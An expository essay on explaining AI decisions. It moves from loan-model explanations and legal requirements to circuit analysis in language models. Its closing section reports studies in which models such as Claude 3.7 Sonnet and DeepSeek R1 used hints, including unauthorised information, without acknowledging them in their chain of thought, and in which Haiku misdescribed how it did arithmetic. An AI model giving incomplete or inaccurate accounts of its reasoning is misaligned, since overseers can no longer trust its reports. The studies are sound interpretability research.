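The lender's list of points would work well with the counterfactual "with high debt, we would have declined your application", which concerns the same applicant and features. The counterfactual corrects the mistaken subtraction, and the list shows that income also earned points, which someone who saw only the counterfactual might not realise. But a counterfactual adds little to a set of decision rules, since both show which feature values change the outcome.

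The proposal is sensible, but Xuan, Sokol and colleagues haven't yet tested it on people. Their formula also needs a way to measure "intelligible information", which depends on the reader as well as the text. They suggest starting with measures such as an explanation's length and the number of features and new concepts in it. Adding a second explanation can also be risky. In Anderson and colleagues' study, students who saw two explanations with different strengths predicted some decisions worse than students who saw neither. A second explanation that corrects one specific mistake might cause less trouble, because it can be as short as a sentence.

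### Amount, delivery and task

In both experiments that scored people's descriptions of a system, those who received the most information did best. The medium level of detail, which Kulesza and colleagues had expected to work best, did badly. Research that Xuan, Small and colleagues cite also suggests that more information helps, and Bove and colleagues found that giving people several counterfactuals improved their understanding and satisfaction. So a designer who cuts an explanation to one sentence, believing that users can't cope with more, is probably underestimating them.

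However, people don't take in everything they are shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a user study whose researchers assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, then changed the study's direction when the data showed otherwise. In the song experiment, people consulted the reasons for each song almost every time but rarely looked at the overview, although the overview led to correct descriptions of the process more often than any other sheet. People may have kept reading the reasons because that was the only sheet that changed from song to song. How an explanation is delivered may therefore matter more for directing attention than for reducing effort, which progressive disclosure failed to do reliably.

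People also need a reason to read an explanation. Kulesza and colleagues cite work by Bunt and colleagues, who found that users with no direct control over a system's reasoning had very little interest in explanations of any kind. A refused applicant who can still pay off a debt has more reason to read a long explanation than one who can't change anything.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people more helps them find faults. Seeing a model's workings made people worse at catching its mistakes in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, but the score bars helped eight of Anderson and colleagues' students find a real flaw. This is possibly because the bars showed the flaw itself, a predicted loss that never happened, while the price model's workings showed only the arithmetic behind a mistaken price. If so, an auditor looking for the lender's deduction for people born abroad needs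 an explanation that shows the deduction on its own line, and more detail about the other features could make it harder to see.

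## Can an explanation be both complete and understandable?

An auditor who wants every rule and an applicant who wants a short reason seem to need different explanations. Gilpin and colleagues think the problem is general. The most accurate explanations are hard to interpret, and the descriptions that are easiest to understand often don't let people predict anything.

One simple sentence, however, completely explains the loan model's decisions: "We approve anyone who has low debt and also has a steady income, a long credit history or both." This rule gives the right decision on all eight inputs, and most people could apply it in their heads. It leaves out the points, so it isn't a complete explanation of the scores. Completeness and interpretability therefore don't conflict for every model.

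### Judging a method at more than one length

Gilpin and colleagues want systems to offer more detailed descriptions alongside simple ones, even if the detailed ones are harder to understand. They also propose judging an explanation method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, instead of at one point. Suppose two methods each produce a short explanation and a long one for the loan model:

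| Method | Explanation with one feature | Decisions right | Explanation with three features | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Approve anyone with low debt | 7 of 8 | 2A + 2B + C, approve at 3 | 7 of 8 |
| Second | Approve anyone with a steady income | 5 of 8 | Approve given low debt and either of the other features | 8 of 8 |

An evaluator would choose the first method after comparing only the short explanations, but the second after comparing only the long ones. The curve shows that the first method gains nothing from its two extra features.

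Proxy models suit this kind of test because researchers can count a proxy's parts and measure how closely it agrees with the original model. DeepRED, which turns a neural network into a decision tree, is near the complete end of the curve. Its trees match the network closely, but Gilpin and colleagues report that they can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build.

### Persuasive explanations

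Researchers could ask people how understandable each explanation is. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which examines the risk of unconscious bias in this approach. Herman argues that human ratings strongly favour simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on them may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

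*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives the example of people rating explanations of how a network recognised a bullmastiff, a breed of guard dog. Someone who knows little about dogs may prefer an explanation that highlights the parts all dogs have over one that highlights what distinguishes a bullmastiff. A method tuned to this person's preferences would get worse at explaining why the network chose that breed.

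People don't always prefer the simplest explanation, though. Participants in Blom and colleagues' experiment rated longer explanations as more complete, and Anik and Bunt's participants trusted detailed explanations more. Long explanations can be persuasive too, so Herman's warning seems to apply to any quality people favor in an explanation when they can't check it against the model.

Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limits, and worse to design the description to hide something undesirable. By this standard, the lender may tell applicants "we approve people with low debt" if they can see that this is only part of the policy, but not to reassure applicants born abroad while deducting 2 points from each of them. Making sure that users understand the limits is difficult, since the people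 in Xuan and colleagues' experiment usually failed to recognise what an explanation left open.

### A separate argument about accuracy

The conflict that Gilpin and colleagues describe concerns different explanations of one model, however accurate that model is. People often confuse it with a supposed trade-off between a model's accuracy and its interpretability, which compares different models. For example, a lender might wonder whether a simple rule would predict repayment as well as a neural network does.

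*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a model too complicated to understand, and says that most people never try to build an interpretable model. If this is right, a lender can often avoid the conflict between completeness and understandability by replacing its model with an interpretable one, though the old model would be no easier to explain.

### Most functions have no short description

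A counting argument shows that completeness and understandability must conflict for some models. With n yes/no features, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. A model can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible decision rules. Three features allow 8 inputs and 256 rules, while twenty allow 1,048,576 inputs and 2 to the power 1,048,576 rules.

Anyone can describe a rule by listing its answers in order, using one bit (a 0 or a 1) for each input. The loan model's list is 11001000. We can estimate how many rules have a shorter description by counting the available descriptions, as Rao (2025) does in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. There are only 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of k bits or fewer, and each can describe at most one rule exactly. Fewer than 1/512 of the rules can therefore have a description at least 10 bits shorter than the full list. For 20 features, this means that more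 than 99.8% of the rules need over 1,048,566 bits, or about 131,000 characters of text, which is as long as a novella.

A better language can't remove the problem. If the lender called a complicated rule "Rule 1", the reader would need a dictionary to find out what that meant. There also aren't enough short names for all the rules.

Allowing a description to be wrong on some inputs shortens it, but not enough to make it understandable. Always answering "decline" is already right on about half the inputs for a typical rule, so suppose we require three quarters. Each description can then serve for at most about 2^(0.81 × 2ⁿ) rules, the number that differ from it on no more than a quarter of the inputs. Describing most rules this accurately therefore takes at least about 0.19 × 2ⁿ bits, or nearly 200,000 bits for 20 features.

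### What the formal theorems add

Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. He proves that a perfect explanation can't be less complex than the model, and that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input.

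These results are almost true by definition. If a shorter program gave the same output as the model on every input, it would be a shorter program for the model. The theorem also doesn't show how many inputs a simpler explanation gets wrong, and one mistake in a million inputs may not matter.

Rao makes the stronger claim that, for rules chosen at random, any description even slightly shorter than the full list will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because a description could store three quarters of the list and give one fixed answer for the rest, whichever is more common there. It would be wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. The counting argument supports the claim only for descriptions less than about a fifth of the full length.

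He also considers models whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs. One can describe such a model approximately by dividing each feature's range into intervals and recording one output for each combination. With ten intervals per feature, three features need 1,000 entries and 20 features need 10²⁰. But this doesn't show that a description has to be that large. A weighted sum of 20 features is also smooth, and 20 weights and a constant are enough to describe it.

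### Why trained models can be exceptions

The counting argument covers all possible rules, but training doesn't pick a rule at random. A model with 20 features and 1,000 adjustable numbers of 32 bits each can be written down in 32,000 bits plus some code. That is about 3% of what most rules for 20 features need, so every model of this size is an exception.

Learning from examples also requires some regularity. If a rule's answers were random, seeing some of them would reveal nothing about the others. A lender's model that predicts how new applicants will repay must have picked up a pattern that they share with earlier applicants. It could still behave erratically for unusual applicants. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may resemble random functions in some regions of their inputs.

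Even an exceptional model can be far too long to read. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 10,000 yes/no features, and the number of bits needed to list the answer for every possible picture would have more than 3,000 digits. ResNet's 50 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take about 1.6 billion bits, which is tiny by comparison but would still fill hundreds of novels.

A network with millions of parameters could compute the one-sentence loan rule, so the number of parameters sets only an upper limit on how long a complete description needs to be. But no general procedure can find the shortest description of every model, so the lender may never discover that one sentence would have been enough. A short description also isn't always easy to use. A few lines of code can generate numbers that look random, and a person who has read the code still can't predict the next number without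 working through the calculation.

Completeness and understandability therefore conflict for models that have no short description, but there is no general way to tell which models those are. Researchers have suggested several ways to avoid the conflict.

### Building a model that people can read in full

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for designing models that are interpretable from the start. She thinks trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could seriously harm society. She describes interpretable models that could replace opaque ones in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

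This approach needs a way to tell which models are interpretable. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* points out that people usually consider regression models inherently explainable because they add up weighted features. But when a model has 10,000 features, saying "they all add up" is true but tells the reader almost nothing. The features might or might not form meaningful groups, such as medications and laboratory results.

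To pass the paper's test, an explanation must cover every part of the model and the ways the parts combine, and it must give evidence for each claim. The intended audience must be able to understand the claims and accept the kind of evidence offered. Passing the test is enough to make a model explainable, but a model may still be explainable if its explanation fails.

Ordinary neural networks are hard to explain in this way because they have no obvious parts. Even a small one with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 1 output has 336 connections. These connections have about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets, and nothing in the layout shows which subsets do something meaningful. A network with fewer connections may have clearer boundaries between its parts.

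The researchers applied their test to PREDICT, a formula that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart disease or stroke. The formula has 12 predictors, including age, smoking and blood pressure, and three interactions between them. The explanation has 12 claims about single predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about how the groups combine.

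The formula for a patient's risk is

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

where S is the chance that a reference patient of the same sex avoids these illnesses for five years, and η adds up the effects of the ways the patient differs from the reference. For women, S is 0.9832, so the reference patient's risk is about 1.7%. Diabetes adds 0.544 to η for a woman of average age, which raises her risk to about 2.9%. As with credit history in the loan model, the effect depends on another feature. Diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 but raises it by less than half at 70.

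PREDICT shows that a model in clinical use can be simple enough to write out in full. Rudin's approach depends on finding an equally good simple model, and PREDICT doesn't show that one exists for every task. Replacing a model also doesn't explain its past decisions. If the lender switches to a simpler model next month, an applicant refused today is still owed an explanation of the old one.

### Answering a narrower question

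A lender can also keep its model and explain less of its behaviour. Rao proves that, under the same complexity limit, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best explanation for all inputs. A contrastive answer can be shorter still, because it doesn't have to approximate the model at all.

People use narrow answers more widely than the provider intended. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and says she would need a balance of $14,000. She plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year, save it, and apply again in two years.

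Her plan assumes that a higher income won't count against her, that being two years older won't matter, and that saving more than the suggested amount won't hurt. None of this follows from the bank's answer, which describes a change to one input with her age and income held fixed. In some models, changing an input by more than the recommended amount can turn an approval back into a refusal. The loan model doesn't do this, but an applicant who sees only one counterfactual can't know that.

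### Offering layers of detail

Another option is to explain a model with a short, plain claim and put the fuller mathematical evidence beneath it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* compares this to medicine. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart, while a pharmacologist examines the clinical trials behind that claim.

But the patient still has to trust that the plain claims match the evidence below them, and in the PREDICT explanation they sometimes don't. One claim is that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the figures in the evidence are 9% for women and 8% for men. A reader who stopped at the claim would think that having smoked adds roughly two to three times as much risk as it does in the model.

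The researchers knew the model and had checked the AI-drafted explanation by hand, but they still missed the mistake. Because of it, the printed explanation also fails its own test, which requires every claim to be valid. Correcting the number would fix this, so the mistake doesn't count against PREDICT itself. The researchers wrote the claims for computing academics, and a version for patients would add another layer to check.

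Layers therefore divide the explanation among readers, but no single reader gets one that is both complete and understandable. This may be good enough if someone independent, such as an auditor, reads every layer.

### Stating the limits

Günther and colleagues' explanation cards keep the short explanation and add a statement of when it holds. Their example for loans uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the card advises opening a savings account and putting 100 Deutschmarks in it. It also contains the following information:

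- The advice holds as long as the applicant's savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may change the decision.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

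To write the first statement, the provider must find a region around the recommended change where the model always approves. This region is defined by lower limits l and upper limits u such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them, where f is the model's score and t is the approval threshold. The provider then has to work out how far the advice applies, rather than leaving that to the applicant. This comes close to meeting Gilpin and colleagues' ethical condition, because the applicant can see some of the limits of the simplification.

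Cards can't make a complicated model simple. If the region is tiny, an accurate card has to include a warning that almost any other change could cancel the advice, which leaves the applicant with little to act on. The list of limits can also be incomplete. For example, the card's warning about jobs and dependants ends with "etc.", so the applicant doesn't learn every feature that could matter.

For the loan model, a few extra words are enough to make the explanation complete. "With high debt, we would have declined your application" covers one input. Adding "whatever your income and credit history" extends the explanation to four.

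### What the EU's highest court required

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK asked for it, and the agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

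An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the agency had reached her score. The information she received also suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the outcome. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a second Austrian court appointed an expert to say what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a 12-month period, so that she could check the answer.

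The second court then asked the Court of Justice what the law requires. The judges began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents in other languages variously suggest that the information should be useful, relevant or important. They decided these meanings complement one another. The law also requires the information to be concise and easy to understand. The main purpose of providing it here is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

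The Court of Justice concluded that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, however complex the process. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The Austrian court, not the Court of Justice, found the "equal weighting" answer inadequate in 2019.

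The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this argument must show the protected information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. This resembles a layered explanation in which a public body reads the layer that the applicant can't.

The judgment doesn't forbid companies from providing formulas. The judges objected to the "mere" communication of a complex formula, so a lender could presumably provide 2A + B + 2BC with a plain explanation. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

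This would help the applicant born abroad who has a steady income, low debt and a short credit history. A contrast with another successful applicant born abroad could hide the 2-point deduction. But if the lender had to say how changing each piece of personal data would have affected the decision, it would have to admit that the same person born locally would have got the loan. This explanation still has the weakness Günther and colleagues describe, because it may not hold when several things change at once.

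Rao argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error in those explanations. The Court of Justice didn't require an explanation that predicts every decision, so its standard avoids part of this problem. But even a single decision by some models may have no explanation that is both short and accurate. Complexity doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation, so a company that uses such a model for decisions like CK's might have to choose a simpler one to comply with the law.

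## How are explanations of large language models checked for omissions?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It may have billions of parameters, and listing them all would not help anyone understand an answer. Researchers therefore look for the internal components that produced the answer, or read the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Either kind of explanation can seem convincing but omit something that affected the answer.

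### A circuit and its three tests

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token's position to another's. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others direct attention away from him, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

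To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues knock out every other attention head by replacing its output with an average. They measure performance, F, by how much higher the model scores Mary than John as the next token, averaged over many such sentences. With M for the model and C for the circuit, they apply three tests:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone should perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
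- **Circuit completeness.** The two should still match after the same damage. For every set K of components in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. This difference is the incompleteness score.
- **Minimality.** Every component v should matter in some situation. For each v there should be a set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance substantially.

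Suppose the lender's program has two components. The first outputs "yes" if the applicant has a steady income and low debt, and the second outputs "yes" if the applicant has low debt and a long credit history. The program approves the loan if either outputs "yes", which is the right decision on all eight inputs. For the applicant with all three features, both components output "yes", but an analyst's circuit includes only the first.

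| Component removed | Model's decision | Circuit's decision | Incompleteness score (approve = 1, decline = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | approve | approve | 0 |
| The first | approve | decline | 1 |

The circuit is faithful for this applicant because it reproduces the approval. Removing the first component from both the model and the circuit reveals the omission, because the model can still approve the applicant using the second component and the circuit cannot. If the analyst adds the second component to the circuit, the model and circuit give the same output whichever components are removed.

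Both components then pass the minimality test too. Removing the first makes a difference only when K includes the second. A component that looked up the applicant's savings and sent the result nowhere would fail, because removing it would make no difference whatever else the analyst removed. Without this test, the analyst could pass the other two tests by calling the whole model the circuit.

### The backups in GPT-2

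Wang and colleagues found a real case of this problem when they knocked out all the name movers at once. Performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect the backups exist because GPT-2's training randomly disabled parts of the network, which encourages redundancy.

Measuring faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output, would not have revealed the backup heads. The final circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance, falling 0.46 short of the model's score of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct name differs from the model by only 0.1, so it is more faithful even though it omits more of the heads involved.

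A full test of circuit completeness would need a comparison for every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, and the final circuit did well on both. They then searched for damaging subsets by adding one component at a time, and found sets with incompleteness scores as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire performance. The circuit failed this test, the hardest of the three, and they could not identify what most of these sets had in common.

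An incomplete circuit can still help people predict a model's behavior. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggests that the model picks the name that appears only once, so they added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct answer, a second time. GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

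### Components that single removals miss

Many methods for finding circuits remove one component at a time, which is a poor way to find backups. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can even make backups appear more important than the primary components. Disrupting one group of GPT-2's heads at a time gave an effect of 0.74 for the backups and only 0.14 for the primary name movers. The name movers seemed unimportant because the backups compensated for their loss. Holding later components at their original values prevents this compensation, and the effects were then 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

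Testing components one at a time can also miss a group whose members have little effect individually but a large effect together. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn invented labels from examples, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints. They tested 288 heads in the language model Llama-3.2-3B, and removing any one of them changed the model's preference for the right label by at most 0.12 nats (a unit for differences in log-probability). Removing 24 of these heads together raised the preference by 1.90 nats, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12.

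*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem by combining removal with restoration. The loan example shows why both are useful. Removing only the applicant's income or only their credit history doesn't change the approval, so neither seems to matter. But when low debt is the only thing in the applicant's favor, restoring either feature gets the loan approved. The paper uses both interventions to distinguish OR gates like this one from AND gates, where every part is necessary, and from "ADDER" gates.

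### Different tests under one name

Some recent work replaces the comparison over every subset with a single removal. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) removes the whole circuit and measures how much performance remains, on a scale from 0 (as bad as removing everything) to 1 (as good as the intact model). It calls this score completeness, and a perfect circuit scores 0. The circuit that contains only the lender's first component scores 1, the worst result, because the second component still produces the approval.

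This test takes little compute, but it can miss backups that work in combination. Suppose a model has three components and approves a loan if at least two of them output "yes", as all three do for our applicant. A circuit of the first two components approves the loan, and removing both from the model leaves only one "yes", so the model declines. The circuit therefore scores perfectly on both faithfulness and the removal test. But if we remove only the first component, the model still has two "yes" outputs and approves, while the circuit has one and declines. Wang and colleagues' test would catch the missing third component.

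A large effect from removing a circuit can also mislead, because the circuit may include components that the model needs for every task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage that the removal does to other tasks from the damage to the task being studied. They evaluate five tasks, including two-digit addition and subject-verb agreement, on three language models. A circuit made up of general-purpose language components would score badly even if removing it stopped the model from choosing "Mary".

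Models with fewer connections may be easier to explain completely. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes one designed for this kind of research. After a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something, the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The paper applies the faithfulness and single-removal measures to the circuit for this prediction, then extracts circuits for 15 more examples. Fourteen of the 15 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median circuit needed 12. These are single predictions by a specially built model, so they don't show that circuits in ordinary models are as small.

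### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. Under the lender's formula, 2A + B + 2BC with approval at 3, an applicant with a steady income and low debt but a short credit history scores 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If an analyst removes the B term, the 1 point for low debt, by setting it to 0, the score falls to 2 and the applicant is refused. If the analyst instead replaces the term with its average over successful applicants, it stays at 1, because every successful applicant has low debt. The score stays at 3, and the term appears irrelevant even though its value never changed.

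Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake by averaging outputs over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over their original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. They also tried replacing outputs with 0, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components depend on receiving a typical value. Replacing an output with 0, like deleting words, can put a model in a state that never occurred in training.

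The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit seems to fall short of the full model or outperform it. Gao and Gao kept 189 heads of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and replaced the other heads' outputs at the point where the model answers. They measured how strongly the model followed the examples in the prompt, which was 2.87 nats for the intact model. The circuit scored 0.16 nats lower than the intact model when the replacements came from another prompt of the same kind, and 0.97 nats higher when they were average values. An overshoot this large suggests that the circuit omits heads that normally suppress the answer, and Gao and Gao found many such heads.

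### More than one circuit can pass

The lender's first and second components are each a faithful circuit for the applicant with all three features. Neither contains anything unnecessary, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness and minimality could publish either one as the explanation. Each component fails the subset test and the pair passes, but nobody can run that test in full on a large circuit. GPT-2's two circuits for "Mary" present the same difficulty, because both are faithful and the hardest search found similarly large incompleteness scores for each.

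A circuit can be tested by comparing it with random sets of connections of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed 100 such sets. This is good evidence that each circuit contains relevant parts, but the comparison can't identify a single correct circuit.

Minimality has several definitions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that removing any single component may break a circuit that would still work if several were removed together. Suppose the lender's program has one component that adds 2 points to every score and another that subtracts 2. Removing either gives the wrong score, but removing both gives the right one. The smallest circuit that gives the right score would therefore omit two steps that the program performs, so it may be too small for somebody who wants to know how the program works.

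The result of the test also depends on the inputs chosen. The circuit with only the lender's first component fails for an applicant with low debt and a long credit history but no steady income. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect in GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences, which is already low, and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

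Gao and Gao's first circuit for the Qwen model had 79 heads and kept almost all of the model's performance when the labels were the invented words "foo" and "bar". When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", it kept only about a quarter of the model's tendency to follow the examples, and they had to add 110 heads to close the gap. The first circuit had therefore left out more than half of the heads involved in how the model learns from examples.

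### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large and may do several unrelated jobs, and so may many individual neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore translate part of the network into units that are easier to label. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process the information at each token's position, with a trained imitation called a cross-layer transcoder. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active for a typical token. The researchers call these units features, although they are internal parts of the network and not inputs. The transcoder and the rest of the original network form the replacement model.

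An attribution graph shows how active units led from one prompt to one output. For example, when the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" through units that promote the names of sports, and another runs from his name through units related to basketball. Both paths lead to the answer, "basketball".

The best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. To explain the output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. Each addition appears in the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but has no explanation of its own. These corrections make the output match the original exactly, so comparing the outputs can no longer reveal an omission. The researchers instead have to measure how much of the graph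 depends on the error nodes.

They first take the absolute strength of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the two scores that follow:

- The completeness score takes the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from something other than an error node. It averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
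- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node.

In a simple graph, one token affects one unit, which affects the output. The unit gets 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from an error node. The output gets 0.8 from the unit and 0.2 from another error node. Each step is 80% explained, so the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it counts only the influence that can be traced through both steps to the token. With a second such unit in the chain, the completeness score would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would fall to about 0.51.

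Ameisen and colleagues give a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a representative graph built with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score fell much more, as one would expect if separate transcoders produce longer chains. In another example, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

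These graphs are still far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors when they recalculate the scores. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, this gives the following results:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is close to the curve that Gilpin and colleagues wanted to use to judge explanations, which has a score for each level of detail. Most readers see simplified diagrams that are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull steps, such as recognising that a prompt is about arithmetic.

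### What the scores don't count

The scores count only error nodes and removed nodes as missing. Attribution graphs also leave out why attention heads attend to one token instead of another, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to units that respond to the letter B beside the correct date. It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which is the main thing to explain. Holding attention fixed adds no error nodes, so this omission doesn't lower the score.

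The graph also normally leaves out inactive units, which can matter to an explanation. Haiku has units that promote declining to answer, and recognising a name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented a fact about somebody, a researcher may need to know why those units were inactive. Comparing prompts about known and unknown people can reveal them, but only if the researcher already suspects what to look for.

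A simple graph can also omit steps that the original model performs. For a puzzle about countries and capitals, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven units for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into units in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read and scores better, but it hides how units for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce one another over several layers.

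Ameisen and colleagues check the graphs by changing units in the original model and measuring the effects. The graph's estimates of how strongly units affect one another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a change, the replacement and original models responded fairly similarly, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. So the graphs predict nearby effects better than the results of a long chain.

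Researchers were still using both scores in late 2026. Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of transcoder for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 100 prompts:

| Transcoder | Active units per token | Unexplained variance | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
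| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |

JumpReLU is the worst at reproducing the original blocks' outputs but comes second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active units, which provide more paths for influence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the extreme case, a graph that includes every original neuron and has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no omissions by this measure, but it is too large to read. A replacement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many units the graph includes.

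### What a model leaves out of its own reasoning

A model's own account is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but the two don't always agree. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method that children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This method gives the right sum, but Haiku's description omits both paths in the graph.

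Haiku wrote that description after giving its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it is more plausibly part of the cause, but it doesn't record the whole computation. The model processes each token through many layers, and only the token it chooses appears in the text. Gao and Gao's models inferred what "foo" and "bar" meant without writing any reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers also gives a model no particular reason to write down everything that influenced them.

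Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured the answer, while others put the answer in the question's metadata or presented it as information obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

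Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were lower, at 20% and 29%, for the hints that would worry a supervisor most, such as the unauthorised information. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

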